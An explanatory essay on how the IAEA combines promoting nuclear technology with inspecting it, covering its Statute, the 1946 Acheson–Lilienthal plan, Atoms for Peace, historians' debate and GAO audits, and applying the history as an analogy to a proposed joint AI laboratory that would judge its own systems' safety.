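# Promotion and oversight in one body: the IAEA, its 1959 agreement with WHO, and the case of a joint AI laboratory

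## What do the IAEA and WHO do, and where can their duties conflict?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. It had 180 member states, according to its annual report for 2024. The World Health Organization (WHO), in Geneva, is the United Nations agency for health. Both organisations' duties cover the effects of radiation on people, and in 1959 they concluded an agreement on how to coordinate their work.

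Critics have long argued that the IAEA cannot both promote nuclear energy and judge it honestly. They also say the 1959 agreement extended this problem to WHO, which WHO denies. Proposals for a joint AI laboratory, an international body that would develop advanced AI for many states, now raise a similar worry. In some versions, the laboratory would also decide whether its own systems were safe.

### The IAEA's objectives and organs

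Governments signed the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, in October 1956. Article II first commits the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It then obliges the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to further a military purpose. The duty to promote is broader because it covers the whole world, while the duty to prevent military use covers only assistance that the agency provides, requests, supervises or controls. The agency's much wider inspection powers today rest on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA checks.

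Article III lists the agency's functions, most of which are promotional: assisting research, supplying materials and equipment, spreading technical information, and training scientists. Safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons, are fifth on the list, and nuclear safety is sixth. The agency sets safety standards "for protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property", in consultation with the UN bodies concerned. These standards apply to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists, but they apply elsewhere only if a state asks.

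So the agency's two kinds of oversight differ greatly in legal force. The nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs traces the history of this difference in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (2017). The founders expected IAEA inspectors to check installations for safety much as they would check them for diversion, but no treaty obliged states to allow it, and the agency gave up the aim in the 1970s. It also sought to make its safety standards binding, but its Board never agreed. Today the IAEA oversees safety by writing standards, sending expert missions to countries that invite them, and assessing accidents afterward. The state where a reactor stands keeps the power to license it or shut it down.

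Two bodies of government delegates, the General Conference and the Board of Governors, have made the agency's policy since its founding (Mayhew, 2026). The Conference meets once a year, with one vote per member, to approve the budget and confirm the Director General. The 35-member Board (IAEA, 2025) does most of the governing. The Conference elects 22 of the Board's members by region for two-year terms. The outgoing Board designates the other 13, and the Statute requires it to choose the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", worldwide or within their region. Countries with large nuclear industries therefore hold their seats more or less permanently. The Board also receives the inspectors' reports when a state breaks its commitments, and must refer any finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

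The third organ is the secretariat, the agency's staff. Separate departments handle safeguards, nuclear safety and security, nuclear energy, and technical cooperation (training, equipment and expert help for member states). All of them answer to one Director General, since 2019 the Argentine diplomat Rafael Mariano Grossi. His speeches cover both oversight and promotion. *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that at the September 2026 General Conference he praised the "silent work" of the inspectors, called the transfer of nuclear technology indispensable, and cited estimates that world nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060.

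### WHO's task

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives WHO a single objective, "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health" (Article 1). WHO has no technology to promote. Article 2 makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work" and requires it to conduct research, give information and advice, help form "an informed public opinion" on health, and collaborate with other UN agencies.

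WHO's highest body is the World Health Assembly, a yearly meeting of delegates from all member states, preferably from their health ministries. The Assembly sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. An Executive Board of 34 people with technical qualifications in health prepares the Assembly's business and carries out its decisions.

WHO's Constitution has no article specifically on radiation, but radiation's effects on people plainly fall under "health". They also fall under the IAEA's duty to set standards for the protection of health. The two bodies can therefore want different things from the same research. A study that found serious harm from a reactor accident would advance WHO's objective. It would also serve the IAEA's safety function, but would set back its work of promoting nuclear energy.

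### From reactor fuel to weapons

A nuclear power programme and a weapons programme can share their hardest step, getting the material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons designers want around 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both grades, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes more than half the effort of enriching it to weapons grade. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from spent fuel for weapons as well as for reuse in reactors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018) identifies enrichment and reprocessing as the main risk and points out that a country with a few reactors needs neither, since it can buy fuel more cheaply on the world market.

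Bunn (2001), in *Civilian Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons Programs*, reviewed the historical record country by country. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes. Pakistan enriched its weapons uranium with centrifuge technology stolen from a contractor to a European civilian enrichment company. In Brazil, staff who had trained in a safeguarded programme moved to a secret military one. Bunn cautions, however, that security fears and domestic politics seem to affect a state's decision to seek weapons more than access to technology does, and that several countries with plenty of material and skill never built a bomb.

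The IAEA uses safeguards to address this overlap. Its *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state, compares it with the state's declarations, works out which checks are needed, carries them out, and draws a conclusion. In much of the fieldwork, inspectors compare a plant's records with the material that is actually there, and they use IAEA seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

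Checking declared material is easier than showing that a state has hidden none. To do the latter, the agency relies on an "additional protocol", a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 reflect this difference. It applied safeguards in 190 states and concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 92, it could conclude this only for declared material. Eight more, including the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, had agreements that cover only particular items or facilities. It drew no conclusion for the remaining 15.

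Safeguards inspections do not assess the risk of accidents. For example, counting the fuel assemblies at a plant does not show whether its cooling pumps would survive a flood.

### Radiation dose and risk

Radiation harms the body by depositing energy in it, which physicists measure in grays (joules per kilogram of tissue). The sievert adjusts this figure for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches, to give a single measure of the risk to health. People receive on average about 2.4 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays. A dose of one sievert within a few hours makes people ill, and four or five sieverts kill about half of those who get no medical care.

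Those effects are not in dispute. The arguments concern small doses to many people, where the feared effect is cancer years later. Two tools dominate the subject. Collective dose is the sum of the doses that everyone in a population receives, in person-sieverts. The linear no-threshold model is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no dose free of risk. A common estimate puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, which gives a simple formula:

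expected extra cancer deaths ≈ 0.05 × collective dose in person-sieverts

If an accident exposed a million people to 10 millisieverts each, the collective dose would be 10,000 person-sieverts, and the linear model would predict 500 deaths from cancer. If one person in five dies of cancer anyway, about 200,000 of the million would die of it without the accident. Chance alone typically shifts that total by about 400 in either direction, so nobody could reliably detect 500 extra deaths from death certificates. A researcher who trusts the linear model will report 500 deaths, while one who thinks it unproven at such doses may report that studies found no detectable increase. Both statements can be honest, but they leave the public with very different impressions. When data cannot settle a question, the institution that chooses the method and the wording has wide latitude in what it reports.

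### Conflict of interest, and three arrangements that people confuse

A body has a conflict of interest when its other duties or rewards give it a reason to judge wrongly, whether or not it does. An accounting firm that audits a company while selling it consultancy has a conflict of interest even if every audit is perfect. Such a conflict can affect an organisation's judgment without anyone lying, through budgets, promotions, and decisions about which experts to invite and which questions to postpone.

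"The IAEA has a conflict of interest" can mean at least two things, and the charge against a self-judging AI laboratory is yet another.

The IAEA promotes nuclear technology and also inspects it for weapons use. Accusing a state reflects badly on a programme that the agency may have helped to build, and it can lose the agency that state's goodwill. But promotion also gives the agency a reason to inspect strictly, because a bomb made from civilian material would damage the standing of nuclear power everywhere. Its inspectors also judge someone else's conduct against a legal agreement, relying largely on measured quantities.

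Promoting a technology while judging its safety is different, because an adverse finding can count against the technology itself in every country at once. A promoter has good reason to want strict standards before an accident, since accidents harm the industry, but after one it gains from a low estimate of the damage. The pressure towards a wrong judgement should therefore be strongest in assessments of past accidents, where the science also leaves the most room for interpretation.

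The IAEA holds both of these positions, as its recent work on finance shows. In a March 2026 statement, the agency's representative in New York said that it had been working for years "to unlock access to financing" for nuclear energy (Okeke, 2026, *IAEA Statement*). The World Bank changed its position in 2025, when it signed a partnership with the IAEA to extend the lives of existing reactors and speed up the development of small ones (IAEA, 2025). When a country now asks the bank about a small reactor, the bank asks the IAEA for its opinion on safety, security and the risk of proliferation, according to Grossi in *Nuclear energy financial concerns improving* (Oppong-Ansah, 2026). The agency thus campaigned for the loans and now advises the lender on the risks. This is a conflict of interest by the definition above, but it is not evidence that any of the advice has been lenient.

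In the remaining arrangement, one body builds or runs a technology and also judges its safety. Its verdict then affects its own project, schedule and reputation, and outsiders may never see the evidence. The IAEA has laboratories but runs no power reactors, so it is not in this position in any way that matters here. Its founders did foresee the possibility. The IAEA Statute allows the agency to acquire its own plants, and Article XII requires its inspectors to examine "all operations conducted by the Agency itself" for safety and for military use. Those inspectors would have reported to the same Director General as the people running the plant.

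A joint AI laboratory that decided for itself whether its systems were safe enough to build or release would be in exactly this position. The IAEA's history is therefore only indirect evidence about such a laboratory. If promotion alone has biased the agency's judgement, that is a warning, since a developer has more at stake than a promoter. A clean record for the IAEA would be much less reassuring, because the agency's judgement has not been tested with a developer's stake in the outcome.

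### What would count as evidence of harm

A conflict of interest does harm when it changes a judgement, which can lead officials to soften findings, delay them or never seek them. Softening can be visible in drafts, if the published text is milder than what the staff wrote and no new data arrived in between. Delay shows in the gap between when officials knew something and when they announced it. Questions never asked are the hardest to document. The best available sign is that other bodies with no stake in the answer thought the question worth asking and had the means to pursue it.

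A bad outcome alone is weak evidence that conflicting duties caused it. Inspectors may miss a secret weapons plant because they were reluctant to look, but also because they had no right to enter, had too little money, or were skilfully deceived by the host state. The IAEA drew no safeguards conclusion for 15 states in 2024 because of an old standard text, written for states with little or no nuclear material, that limits what inspectors can establish. This could be mistaken for indulgence, but the Board replaced the text in 2005, and the agency has been pressing the remaining states to amend or cancel their versions. Similarly, a low estimate of deaths from an accident may only reflect doubts about the linear model. Stronger evidence of a conflict would be a body using one method in its technical report and another, with more reassuring results, in its press release.

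Evidence can also count against bias, as when an agency that promotes nuclear power gives advice one would not expect from a promoter. Hibbs, who thinks every country with nuclear power shares the IAEA's difficulty, recalls a four-day seminar the agency held in 2006 for states newly interested in reactors. The head of an East African delegation arrived expecting a first plant in ten years and left expecting it in thirty. This is a single anecdote about planning advice, where the agency has little to lose by being candid.

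## Why does one agency both promote nuclear power and inspect it?

The IAEA's founders could have set up an inspectorate and left promotion to someone else. The best argument against this split came from a report written ten years earlier. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, the chairman, who headed a federal power agency called the Tennessee Valley Authority; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an international body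 that would both develop atomic energy and police it.

### The 1946 case for combining the tasks

Barnard and his fellow consultants first looked for a way to enforce a ban on atomic weapons through inspection, but gave up on it as they learned more. Nuclear power and bombs require much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with a plant it was entitled to run. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. The consultants expected threats, bribes and diplomatic quarrels to follow.

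The consultants also doubted that a body with only police duties could stay competent. An inspector cannot look for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of, and a country that wanted to cheat would keep such a principle secret. The controlling agency therefore had to do its own research and know the plants as well as their operators did. The consultants argued that it should even study atomic explosives, because otherwise it could not tell which materials and activities had become dangerous.

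Good people would not want the job either. Auditing accounts and hunting for bad faith would give inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Such work might attract the kind of man who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, while a new industry with discoveries still to make would attract the kind who had gone into the airlines.

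The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Countries would keep most research, the medical and scientific uses of radioactive materials, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat beforehand to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants estimated that about half of all nuclear power would come from the Authority's own plants.

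International ownership would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority could legally mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a violation whatever the owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority's staff would also do much of the inspecting in the course of other work. Geologists surveying for new deposits would be well placed to notice a secret mine, and engineers who came to advise on a reactor would see whether anyone had altered it. The Authority could choose designs that were easy to audit. It would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no lead over the others.

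This is a strong argument for letting inspectors do research and run plants, but a weaker one for having them promote nuclear power. Inspectors can stay ahead of cheats without anyone persuading more countries to build reactors. Only the point about recruitment comes close to supporting promotion, since it relies on the appeal of a growing industry. The consultants said little about who would oversee the Authority. They suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, might do so roughly as committees of Congress oversee American agencies, and left the details to later negotiators. By "dangerous" they meant useful for making bombs, not liable to accidents.

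### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) kept the argument that the Authority had to be the world's leader in the field in order "to comprehend, and therefore to detect, misuse of atomic energy". He listed fostering beneficial uses among its duties. His own addition was punishment for violators that no great power could veto.

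The Soviet Union answered five days later by proposing the reverse order: states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. In *History of the IAEA*, which the agency commissioned for its fortieth anniversary, Fischer doubts that Stalin would ever have accepted such a transfer of power to an international body, especially one the West would probably lead. Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb programme. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. American policy also made agreement harder, because within weeks of Baruch's speech Congress barred the exchange of information even on industrial uses of atomic energy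 until effective safeguards existed.

In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system in which countries would run their own nuclear programmes and report on them to international inspectors. The United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate. Fischer points out that the proposal resembled the system the NPT created two decades later, except that it would also have covered the two great powers.

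By 1953 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and it seemed too late to verify that neither great power had hidden a stock of weapons. American companies were also starting to worry about losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians. On 8 December President Eisenhower offered the UN General Assembly a more modest idea, soon known as Atoms for Peace. The nuclear powers would donate material to an international agency, leaving less for bombs, and the agency would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. He recommended the plan because it could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

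The bank failed. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. The agency survived, but with much less power than the 1946 planners had wanted.

| | Atomic Development Authority, as planned in 1946 | IAEA, under its 1956 Statute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | States and companies own them |
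| What inspectors may check | Every route to a bomb | Projects the agency assists, and others that states submit |
| Research | The Authority leads the world, explosives included | The agency assists its members' research |
| Response to violations | Punishment without a veto, in Baruch's version | Report to the Security Council, where the veto applies |
| Promotion | One of several duties | First of two objectives |

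American officials saw that promotion and control conflicted while they were preparing for the final conference on the Statute. Fischer quotes the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which called the two aims contradictory because "the success of the one tended to hurt the cause of the other". John Hall, who ran the Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should withdraw its offer. He decided against it because withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower and leave the market to suppliers less concerned about the spread of weapons. The Soviets had seen the problem sooner. When Molotov protested that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world, the American diplomat Gerard Smith had to explain to his own Secretary of State that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When asked how they would prevent this, the Americans could say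 only that "ways could be found".

The negotiations weakened the agency further. Eight Western countries and uranium producers wrote the first full draft. In 1956 the group grew to twelve, including the Soviet Union, Brazil and India. India worked to soften the safeguards, with some Soviet support. More than eighty states attended the final conference. The text they approved required members only to pay their share of the agency's costs, and it allowed inspection only where the agency provided assistance.

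The IAEA was therefore close to what the 1946 consultants had called hopeless, an inspectorate for reactors under national control. It combined promotion with oversight, as they had proposed, but most of their reason for doing so no longer applied, because the IAEA neither owned the dangerous plants nor led the world in nuclear research. The purpose of promotion was now to give states a reason to join.

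### Technology in return for inspection

Most governments in the 1950s wanted nuclear technology, but hardly anyone wanted inspectors. Developing countries suspected that safeguards were a way for the great powers to keep the technology to themselves, and industrial countries feared spies in their factories. Hopes for the technology were high. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first UN conference on atomic energy, predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion, the energy source of the sun, within twenty years. The head of the US Atomic Energy Commission looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, calls the resulting arrangement a carrot-and-stick approach, in which countries got access to the technology in return for accepting control over its use.

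At first this bargain worked project by project. A state that received a reactor or fuel through the agency had to let inspectors check that it did not use them for weapons. There was little to check, and the agency hired its first inspector two years after it opened and carried out its first inspection only in 1962. Most supplies did not go through the agency, because Congress preferred to choose America's customers itself. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Most of these agreements provided for the IAEA to take over the inspections eventually.

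The NPT of 1968 extended the bargain to every state without nuclear weapons that joined. These states promised never to acquire such weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. In return, the treaty assured them of access to peaceful nuclear technology. The agency had no part in writing the treaty, but it had to both carry out the inspections and help provide the technology.

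The agency funds inspection and promotion differently. Every member must pay an assessed contribution to the regular budget, which covers safeguards and the running of the agency. Technical cooperation, which is why many poorer members joined, depends mostly on voluntary contributions. The programme began in 1959 and was worth some $60 million a year by the mid-1990s, according to Fischer. A rich country can give less for training foreign radiologists, for example, but it cannot withhold its share of the cost of inspections without breaking its obligations.

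The countries that receive the agency's help also vote on its budget. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, sorted the future members in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) by what they would contribute. A few produced nuclear material and would need no help. Some had uranium ore or technical skill to offer and would also receive help. The majority had neither and would mostly be recipients. The drafters gave most power to the Board because the producers would supply nearly everything, but they left approval of the budget to the General Conference, where recipients would outnumber producers. As more states joined the talks, the Conference also gained the right to discuss any matter within the Statute and make recommendations on it.

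The Statute gives recipient countries more bargaining power by requiring a two-thirds majority for the amount of the budget in the Board as well as in the Conference. If all 35 Board members vote, 12 can block it. A Director General who wants more money for inspectors therefore has good reason to offer something to the countries that joined for technology. From the 1970s many developing states acted as a bloc, resisting stronger safeguards while demanding more technical help. They could also win votes on other matters, as when the Board removed apartheid South Africa from its seat in 1977. The Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus in the UN system, still lobbies for more emphasis on technical cooperation.

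### Roehrlich's defence of the double task

The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich has made the fullest case that this arrangement helped the agency. *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), her history of the IAEA, draws on long-closed archives and interviews with two former Directors General. She concludes that the agency's contradictory duties, an apparent weakness, contributed to its success. States needed a tangible reason to stay in the safeguards system, so technical cooperation "remains vital for the IAEA's legitimacy and broad acceptance". Technical cooperation also gave diplomats and scientists from hostile countries a reason to meet. Work on isotopes and reactors let the agency present itself as technical rather than political. Roehrlich calls this image "a myth that everybody knew was a myth", but considers it useful.

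*Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024) contains reviews of the book by three fellow historians and Roehrlich's reply. All three admired the book. Akira Kurosaki raises the most fundamental objection. He notes that Roehrlich measures the agency's success by its survival and acceptance, not by how many bombs it prevented. He also finds no evidence in the book that the agency's leaders feared for its survival, or that they weighed the danger of spreading technology against the danger of losing members. He asks whether the IAEA would have stopped mattering if it had withheld some technology to prevent proliferation.

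Roehrlich agreed that she had not assessed whether the agency stopped anyone from building weapons. She called Kurosaki's question about withholding technology "mostly an academic question", because the Statute rests on both sharing technology and denying it, and the agency needs the trust of members who value one more than the other. That explains why no Director General could have dropped promotion, but not whether the founders had to include it in the Statute.

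Toshihiro Higuchi pointed to a different gap in the book, which has much less on combining promotion with nuclear safety than on combining it with weapons inspection. He asked why the agency had become active in nuclear security, the protection of materials from theft and attack, while remaining passive on safety. Roehrlich replied that the agency was only as strong as its members allowed, and that they had always preferred to take the lead on safety themselves. Her defence rests on a bargain in which states accept inspectors in exchange for technology. That bargain cannot justify combining promotion with safety judgements, since most states never accepted binding safety inspections.

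Melina Antonia Buns thought the nuclear industry was missing from Roehrlich's account. Companies that sell a technology have a stake in what an agency promoting it does, and Buns wanted to know what role they had played inside the IAEA. She and Higuchi both wanted more on the other organisations in the field. One of these, the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also promotes nuclear power. This matters to Roehrlich's argument because states could go there for promotion without inspection.

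Maria Rentetzi, who introduced the discussion, rejects the premise that the agency's tasks conflict. She and Angela Creager argued in 2021 that the young IAEA deliberately made itself the dominant supplier of radioactive materials, standards and guidelines, and that it was building a body of world nuclear law on which an industry could grow. On this view, the double mandate was "not paradoxical at all", because common rules helped to open the market. This account fits the agency's safety work better than Roehrlich's does. It is also less comforting, because a body that writes safety rules partly to help an industry grow has a reason to write rules the industry will accept.

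Marc Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, doubts that the agency has been much of a success. He accepts that it survived the Cold War but says few would call it thriving. He describes an organisation that the great powers designed to preserve their own position, with no means to stop a state that breaks the rules.

### Would states have accepted inspection without the technology?

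The record of the 1950s and 1960s suggests that many buyers avoided inspection when they could. Talks over Canadian uranium for France collapsed because Canada insisted on safeguards, and in 1963 France bought from South Africa instead, with no safeguards and at a third of the Canadian price. France already had the bomb, so it had more to hide than most customers. But many other countries accepted looser terms from the Soviet Union, which asked only for a pledge of peaceful use and the return of used fuel. By 1968 it had agreements with 26 countries.

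The offer of technology did not always win a country's cooperation, however. India was a founding member of the IAEA and received a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, yet it refused to join the NPT and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Two IAEA inspectors were in the country at the time, and one learned of the test from the newspapers at his hotel.

Other states accepted full inspection although they needed little from the agency. West European countries signed the NPT even though they had their own nuclear industries and some were worried enough about industrial espionage to ask to inspect themselves. Fischer counted 40 to 50 countries in the 1990s that had the technical ability to make a simple nuclear device, and thought that most of them chose not to for political reasons. Some were protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, and some would have made their own region more dangerous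 by building a bomb. Such a government has its own reason to welcome inspectors, who can also reassure it about its rivals.

Roehrlich's thesis is therefore most convincing for the poorer states that joined in the agency's first two decades. Even for them, it shows only that somebody had to offer technology. The supplier was usually the United States or the Soviet Union, and a supplier can make inspection a condition of sale without involving the inspectors in promotion. A separate inspectorate, however, would have given governments no reason to keep coming to Vienna when they had no inspections to discuss. That may have mattered a great deal, but there is no way to test it.

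Davenport reports that several states have refused to negotiate an additional protocol, which would give inspectors wider access, arguing that the great powers are making nuclear technology too burdensome to obtain. Developing countries made much the same complaint in the 1950s.

### Promotion since 2024

The agency long promoted nuclear power rather quietly. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 damaged its credibility, it made this work less prominent and began to present nuclear energy as good for the climate. According to Kurosaki, it toned down its advocacy again in the years around the Fukushima accident of 2011, while seeking a larger role in safety and security. In the 2010s it adopted the motto "Atoms for Peace and Development", which put the emphasis back on technical help.

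The IAEA now promotes nuclear power openly. In March 2024, it and the Belgian government brought national leaders to Brussels for the first Nuclear Energy Summit. Its partnership with the World Bank followed a year later, and Grossi was still arguing for expansion at the General Conference of September 2026. Eisenhower intended the agency to distribute uranium, but today it can help a country get a loan.

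Critics object to the combination of promotion and inspection itself. The German physicist Neuneck (2017) called the mandate contradictory from the start. Higuchi argues that the agency's commitment to nuclear power has put it increasingly at odds with antinuclear activists. Rentetzi argues that the war in Ukraine has destroyed the assumption behind the mandate, that civilian and military uses of nuclear energy can be kept apart. In 2022 Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site and then the Zaporizhzhia power station, which made a civilian plant a military problem.

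The agency can answer that promotion is the first objective in its Statute, so a Director General who refused to promote atomic energy would be ignoring his instructions. Its staff also point to what it can do in a crisis. Margaret Doane, a Deputy Director General, told Rentetzi in January 2023 that the agency's information from Zaporizhzhia was "very reliable" because it had its own people there.

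The Statute does direct the agency to promote atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity", but that contribution includes cancer treatment and crop research as well as power stations. The Statute does not require the agency to hold summits promoting reactors or lobby banks to pay for them. Those are choices that the agency's leaders and member states could make differently.

World Bank loans may also be creating a new form of the old bargain. The Bank consults the IAEA about small reactors, so a government that wants a loan for one has a new reason to stay on good terms with the inspectors.

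## Has promotion weakened the IAEA's weapons inspections?

Critics who say promotion has weakened the IAEA's inspections usually make one of two claims. Some think the agency's technical cooperation helps governments towards a bomb, which makes its inspectors' work harder. Others think the agency is too lenient when it inspects countries that want nuclear technology, because it is keen to spread that technology. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

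### How a project gets approved

Most of the IAEA's technical cooperation has little to do with weapons. The programme funds work on tsetse flies, cancer treatment and crop breeding as well as nuclear power. In 2007 it spent more than $93 million in 122 countries and territories, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The United States was paying about a quarter of the programme's budget, and GAO examined whether the money was going to states that might misuse it.

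The programme works in two-year cycles. A project that the Board approved in November 2008 would have started as a concept that a government sent to Vienna in September 2007 or later. IAEA officials screened the concepts that autumn, and governments turned them into full proposals by the following March. By July the secretariat had decided which proposals to back. Member states discussed these around the time of the General Conference in September, and in November the Board's technical cooperation committee and then the Board gave final approval. One approval covers a project's whole life, typically three or four years.

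While a proposal is being developed, only the agency and the country applying know its details. The governments on the Board, which make the final decision, learn about it late.

The programme's rules require officials to judge requests by their technical merit and value to the country's development, and bar political conditions that conflict with the Statute. The programme's head told the auditors that in the programme "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries". A state could get help without belonging to the NPT or letting inspectors check all its nuclear material. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1998, received $17.3 million between 1997 and 2007. In 2007 about 46% of the programme's money went to states and territories with no additional protocol in force, where inspectors had limited means of finding hidden nuclear work.

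The agency attached safeguards conditions to individual projects, but it did not use the programme as a whole to win wider access for its inspectors, even though its founders had offered technology in return for inspection. The US State Department did not want to push for such use of the programme either. Its officials told GAO that paying the full American share, whoever received the help, kept up international support for the agency and its safeguards.

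### How well the agency screens for weapons risks

Equipment and training can be used for both medicine and bombs. The agency therefore applies safeguards to whatever it supplies in four sensitive fields: uranium enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium handling, and heavy water production. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors are well suited to making plutonium. Experts from the US national laboratories thought the list was too short. For example, someone who learns to design and run an ordinary power reactor also learns things that would help them build a reactor to make plutonium for weapons.

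The agency's inspectors did not regularly help screen projects until 2004, 45 years after the programme began. That year the Safeguards Department began reviewing new proposals and requests to buy equipment for existing projects. It keeps the results secret, even from member governments. When GAO asked how many proposals had raised concern, IAEA officials declined to answer, so GAO could not judge whether the reviews worked.

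The United States had been running its own check in the meantime. From 1998 to 2006, the Department of Energy and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals, but for 1,519 of them (97%) they had only the title. They marked 43 as a possible risk or as needing more information. The IAEA approved at least 34 of these and rejected four, and the auditors did not trace the other five.

The 97% figure describes only what American reviewers received; the agency's own staff had the full proposals. A mark against a project also did not mean that it would help anyone build a bomb. But if the programme's largest donor usually could not tell what a project involved, smaller countries on the Board were unlikely to do better. The United States was also partly at fault. The State Department could document its follow-up in only one of the 43 cases, and the office responsible had shrunk from 14 staff to five.

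That one case arose in 2006, when Iran asked for help with a project called "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The project was for a heavy-water reactor near the town of Arak. Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but it could also have made plutonium for weapons. The Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005. The secretariat still approved the project for funding, and it failed only because the United States and other governments objected at the Board. Since the internal reviews are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the Safeguards Department missed the danger or was overruled by colleagues.

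Some of this has since improved. Aloise, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told Congress in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) that governments had received descriptions of the 2010 proposals five weeks before the vote instead of the usual two. The Energy Department official who coordinated the American reviews welcomed the extra time but thought the descriptions had hardly improved and were still not enough to judge the risk. State Department officials reported getting fuller information, and getting it sooner, and GAO closed the matter as settled. The auditors had also wanted the IAEA to share the results of its internal reviews, but they recorded no such change.

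The agency also gives about 1,600 fellowships a year for study abroad. Until 2011, it had no systematic way to find out whether former fellows were still doing peaceful work. It then set up an online system to keep in touch with them, but taking part is voluntary, so a scientist who has moved to a secret weapons programme can stop replying.

### Does the help lead to weapons?

Weak screening matters more if the help makes states more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested this in 2014 with data on IAEA projects since 1972. They looked separately at help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel and includes enrichment and reprocessing. States that received this help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

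The political scientist Nicholas Miller reviewed their study in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) and counts it among those that come closest to testing whether nuclear power itself leads to weapons. Those studies often find only a weak link. If both results are right, the risk depends on the kind of help a country gets, and training doctors to use isotopes should not be a concern.

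The main difficulty with such a finding is that the pursuit of weapons may have led to the help. A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium. The data would then show a country that received fuel-cycle help and sought weapons, even if the help changed nothing. Researchers usually try to address this by comparing the help a country received in one year with what it did in the next. That removes the crudest errors but cannot rule out reverse causation, because a government may decide to seek weapons years before outsiders can date its programme. Controlling for wealth, industry and military rivalries also helps only partly, because secret intentions don't appear in the statistics.

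Pakistan, North Korea and Syria show how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Pakistan launched its weapons programme early in 1972, so later help cannot have prompted the decision, though it may have made the work easier. North Korea secretly began building a reactor around 1980, joined the NPT in 1985, and told the IAEA about its reactors only in 1992. Satellite images later showed that no power lines ran to them. Syria received $14.5 million in technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007, when it allegedly built a secret reactor.

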